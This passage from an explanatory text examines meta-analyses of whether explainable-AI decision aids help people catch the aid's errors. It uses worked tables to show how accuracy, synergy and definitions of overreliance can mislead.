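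Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between people who could see the formula and people who couldn't essentially disappeared. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those shown a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Both results fit the idea that people need to look at the case before the model's reasoning takes up their attention.

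Much like a normative explanation, the note showed people that the case was unlike most others, as the leak range does for the pump with the blocked inlet. A mechanic could catch the pump error without knowing where the aid switches, and knowing it wouldn't help much. Understanding the aid would help more with an error like the oil-temperature rule, but only if the mechanic noticed it.

If people can predict an aid well after reading an explanation, it is therefore worth testing whether the explanation also helps them catch errors, but their prediction score can't replace that test. People who predict the aid poorly may still benefit from the explanation, as Tom's case shows. Experimenters could learn more by adding a few prediction questions to a task in which people accept or reject the aid's outputs. If counterfactuals work by improving understanding, the people who predict the aid best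 after reading them should also reject more of its wrong outputs, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

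## Results pooled across experiments

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to measure a modest effect on error detection. A meta-analysis can be more precise because it averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 papers. On average, people made the right decision slightly more often when an aid explained its outputs than when it didn't. This average does not show whether they caught more of the aid's errors.

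### Which studies qualified

Haag looked for experiments on explanations that used feature importance, counterfactuals or examples from the aid's data. Participants had to see the explanation while making decisions that could be judged right or wrong. Each study also needed a control group that had either no aid or an aid that gave its output without an explanation.

Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support, because what they learn from one can affect how they do with the next. That rules out designs like those of the 2021 maintenance experiment and Lee and Chew's stroke experiment. Haag also excluded tasks in which people predict the aid's output, as many participants did with the alcohol app. Of the experiments described so far, the 27 papers include only the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues.

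### A small gain over an unexplained aid

| Comparison | Participants | Effect on accuracy (95% interval) | Variation beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained aid against no aid | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Explained aid against unexplained aid | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

The effects are in standard deviations. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about 8 points, and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of just over 1 point. The larger effect includes the benefit of the aid's advice, so only the comparison with an aid that gives no explanation isolates what the explanation added.

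The last column gives the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't account for. In the comparison with an aid that gave no explanations, five unusual results produced most of this variation. Without them, the share falls to 15% and the average effect is 0.10, so explanations seem to have made a similarly small difference in most settings.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poorly documented random assignment or the removal of participants after assignment. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Without the four high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

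Haag used Egger's test and found no sign of publication bias in either comparison. The test checks whether small studies report larger effects than large ones, as they would if researchers published small studies only when the results were favourable. It would miss selective reporting that affected large and small studies equally. Haag also excluded eight papers because their authors did not supply the necessary standard deviations.

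### Counterfactuals and contrasts in the pool

In Haag's moderator analysis, the size of the effect did not vary significantly with the type of explanation (p = 0.49).

| Type of explanation | Effect compared with an unexplained aid (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Examples | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

The three types may still differ in how well they work. The estimate for counterfactuals is 0.09 lower than the estimate for examples, which are the closest of the three to normative explanations. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.40 lower to 0.22 higher, so counterfactuals could be moderately worse than examples or somewhat better.

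The counterfactual group is also small and mixed. By the descriptions in Haag's appendix, it contains 10 of the 33 studies, and three of the 10 tested rules known as anchors, including the rules from the insulin study. Haag counts anchors as counterfactuals because they serve a similar purpose, although they describe changes that would not alter the output. An anchor for the pump might be that the aid reports a leak whenever the flow is below 8.38, whatever the oil temperature. One of the other seven studies had no control group that used the aid without explanations, so at most six studies of counterfactuals in the narrow sense can have contributed to the estimate of −0.02.

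The meta-analysis has no separate group for contrastive explanations. Haag puts answers to "Why not?" under feature importance, along with answers to "Why?" and "How?", so any effect of naming a foil is mixed into that group's 0.11. The meta-analysis can't show whether a contrast improves on a normative explanation, which the 2023 maintenance experiment tested.

### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

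For catching errors, a more basic limitation is the outcome. Haag pooled the share of right decisions across all outputs and did not analyse wrong outputs separately. When an aid gives one of two possible answers, a person's accuracy depends on three rates:

accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the share of the aid's outputs that are correct, f is the false-alarm rate and h is the hit rate. If a is large, accuracy depends mostly on how many correct outputs people accept.

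Suppose three experiments test the same explanation with aids of different quality. In each, the explanation makes people more willing to accept the aid's outputs, so the false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 20% and the hit rate from 60% to 40%.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors caught per 100 outputs, without and with explanation | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
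| 90% | 6, then 4 | 69% | 76% | +7 |
| 80% | 12, then 8 | 68% | 72% | +4 |
| 60% | 24, then 16 | 66% | 64% | −2 |

If the three experiments count equally, the pooled gain in accuracy is 3 percentage points. That is more than twice Haag's effect of 0.09, which would be 1.35 points if the standard deviation were 15 points. Yet in every experiment, people caught a third fewer errors with the explanation and became worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, with d′ falling from about 0.78 to 0.59. The explanation changed people's behaviour in the same way each time, but it raised accuracy only when the aid was right more than two thirds of the time.

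How far this applies to the real average depends on how accurate the aids were. Haag could not test the aid's accuracy as a moderator, because most studies did not report possible moderators of this kind, or the moderators varied too little between studies. If the aids were mostly correct in most studies, people could have gained 0.09 just by accepting more of the outputs.

Two studies in Haag's appendix found that examples improved accuracy, so both count as successes in a meta-analysis of accuracy, but their results on error detection differed. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals, the examples also made people better at detecting the aid's errors. In one by Chiaburu and colleagues on identifying wild bees, people who saw examples tended to trust the aid blindly.

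Accuracy can also stay level while reliance changes. Reingold and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Showing evidence both for and against the aid's verdict reduced overreliance compared with showing only the evidence for it, but accuracy did not change significantly. Jakubik and colleagues found no significant differences between kinds of support in a lending task, yet people who saw counterfactuals tended to rely on the AI's predictions, especially the wrong ones. This tendency conflicts with the result of the stroke experiment.

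### Other pooled results

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) is an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, so agreement between the two is not independent support. According to the later version, the only previous meta-analysis of the question covered nine papers and also found a small, though non-significant, gain over an aid without explanations.

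The results are less favourable when the person and the AI together are compared with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues made this comparison, calling a positive difference synergy, and found that the pair did worse on average by this measure and that explanations did not solve the problem. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) used the same measure to re-analyse 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. They separated studies in which people were given the right answer after each case from those in which they weren't.

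| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The figure of −0.31 and Haag's small positive effect can both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. In an invented example, a person and an aid each judge the same 100 cases.

| | Right decisions | Aid's errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 80) |
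|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65 | | |
| Person with unexplained aid | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Person with explained aid | 73 | 10 | 17 |
| Aid alone | 80 | 0 | 0 |

On Haag's measures, a person using the explained aid gets 8 more decisions right than with no aid and 1 more than with an unexplained aid. On the synergy measure, that person still gets 7 fewer right than the aid alone.

Synergy does not measure error detection either. When the aid is better than the person and there are two possible answers, synergy is positive only if the person rejects more wrong outputs than correct ones. Here the person rejects 10 wrong outputs and 17 correct ones. Someone who accepted every output would catch no errors, yet their synergy would be zero, which is better than the average of −0.31.

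The result for feedback is more promising, because people who find out when the aid was wrong could learn which explanations to distrust. But only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came with feedback, and their interval includes zero. None of the studies compared people with and without feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Its direction did hold when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study features one at a time. The benefit might also be hard to reproduce at work, because a mechanic who inspects a pump only after rejecting a diagnosis never finds out about the wrong diagnoses they accepted.

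*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, examines whether explainability is associated with greater trust, not whether people reject more wrong outputs.

### One set of decisions, three rates of overreliance

Results on wrong outputs are hard to pool because researchers measure them in incompatible ways. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies measure only whether the final decision follows correct or incorrect advice, which the reviewers call the traditional view. Another ten measure whether people were right to switch or keep their answer when it first differed from the AI's. The remaining two classify every case by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

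Suppose people judge 400 cases, giving a first answer before they see the aid's output, and the aid is wrong in 100 of them. In those 100 cases, their first answer is right in 60 and matches the aid's mistake in 40. After seeing the output, they abandon 15 of the 60 right answers and keep all 40 mistakes. In the 300 cases where the aid is correct, their first answer differs from the aid's in 90.

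| What counts as overreliance | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ending with the aid's wrong answer | (15 + 40) / 100 | 55% |
| Abandoning a right answer, as a share of right first answers to wrong outputs | 15 / 60 | 25% |
| Abandoning a right answer, as a share of all initial disagreements | 15 / 150 | 10% |

Raees and Papangelis use the broadest definition when they compare the three views and the narrowest in their list of formulas. Researchers who combine rates from different studies in a meta-analysis without checking the definitions could mistake differences in definition for effects of the explanations.

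The choice of rate also affects which improvements an experiment can detect. If an explanation helped people notice half of the 40 mistakes they shared with the aid, the hit rate would rise from 45% to 65%, and overreliance in the broad sense would fall from 55% to 35%. The other two rates would not change, because they exclude mistakes that people made before they saw the aid's output. They also require people to give an answer before seeing that output, which 20 of the 22 studies had them do in at least one experiment. The students in the 2021 maintenance experiment saw the aid's diagnosis before giving their own, so neither rate could be calculated for them.

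Many studies don't report enough to convert one measure into another. Only 13 of the 22 in the review report overreliance, and eight of those also report underreliance. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to publish their data for each participant and trial. With those data, a meta-analyst could count hits and false alarms the same way for every experiment, including those that reported only accuracy.
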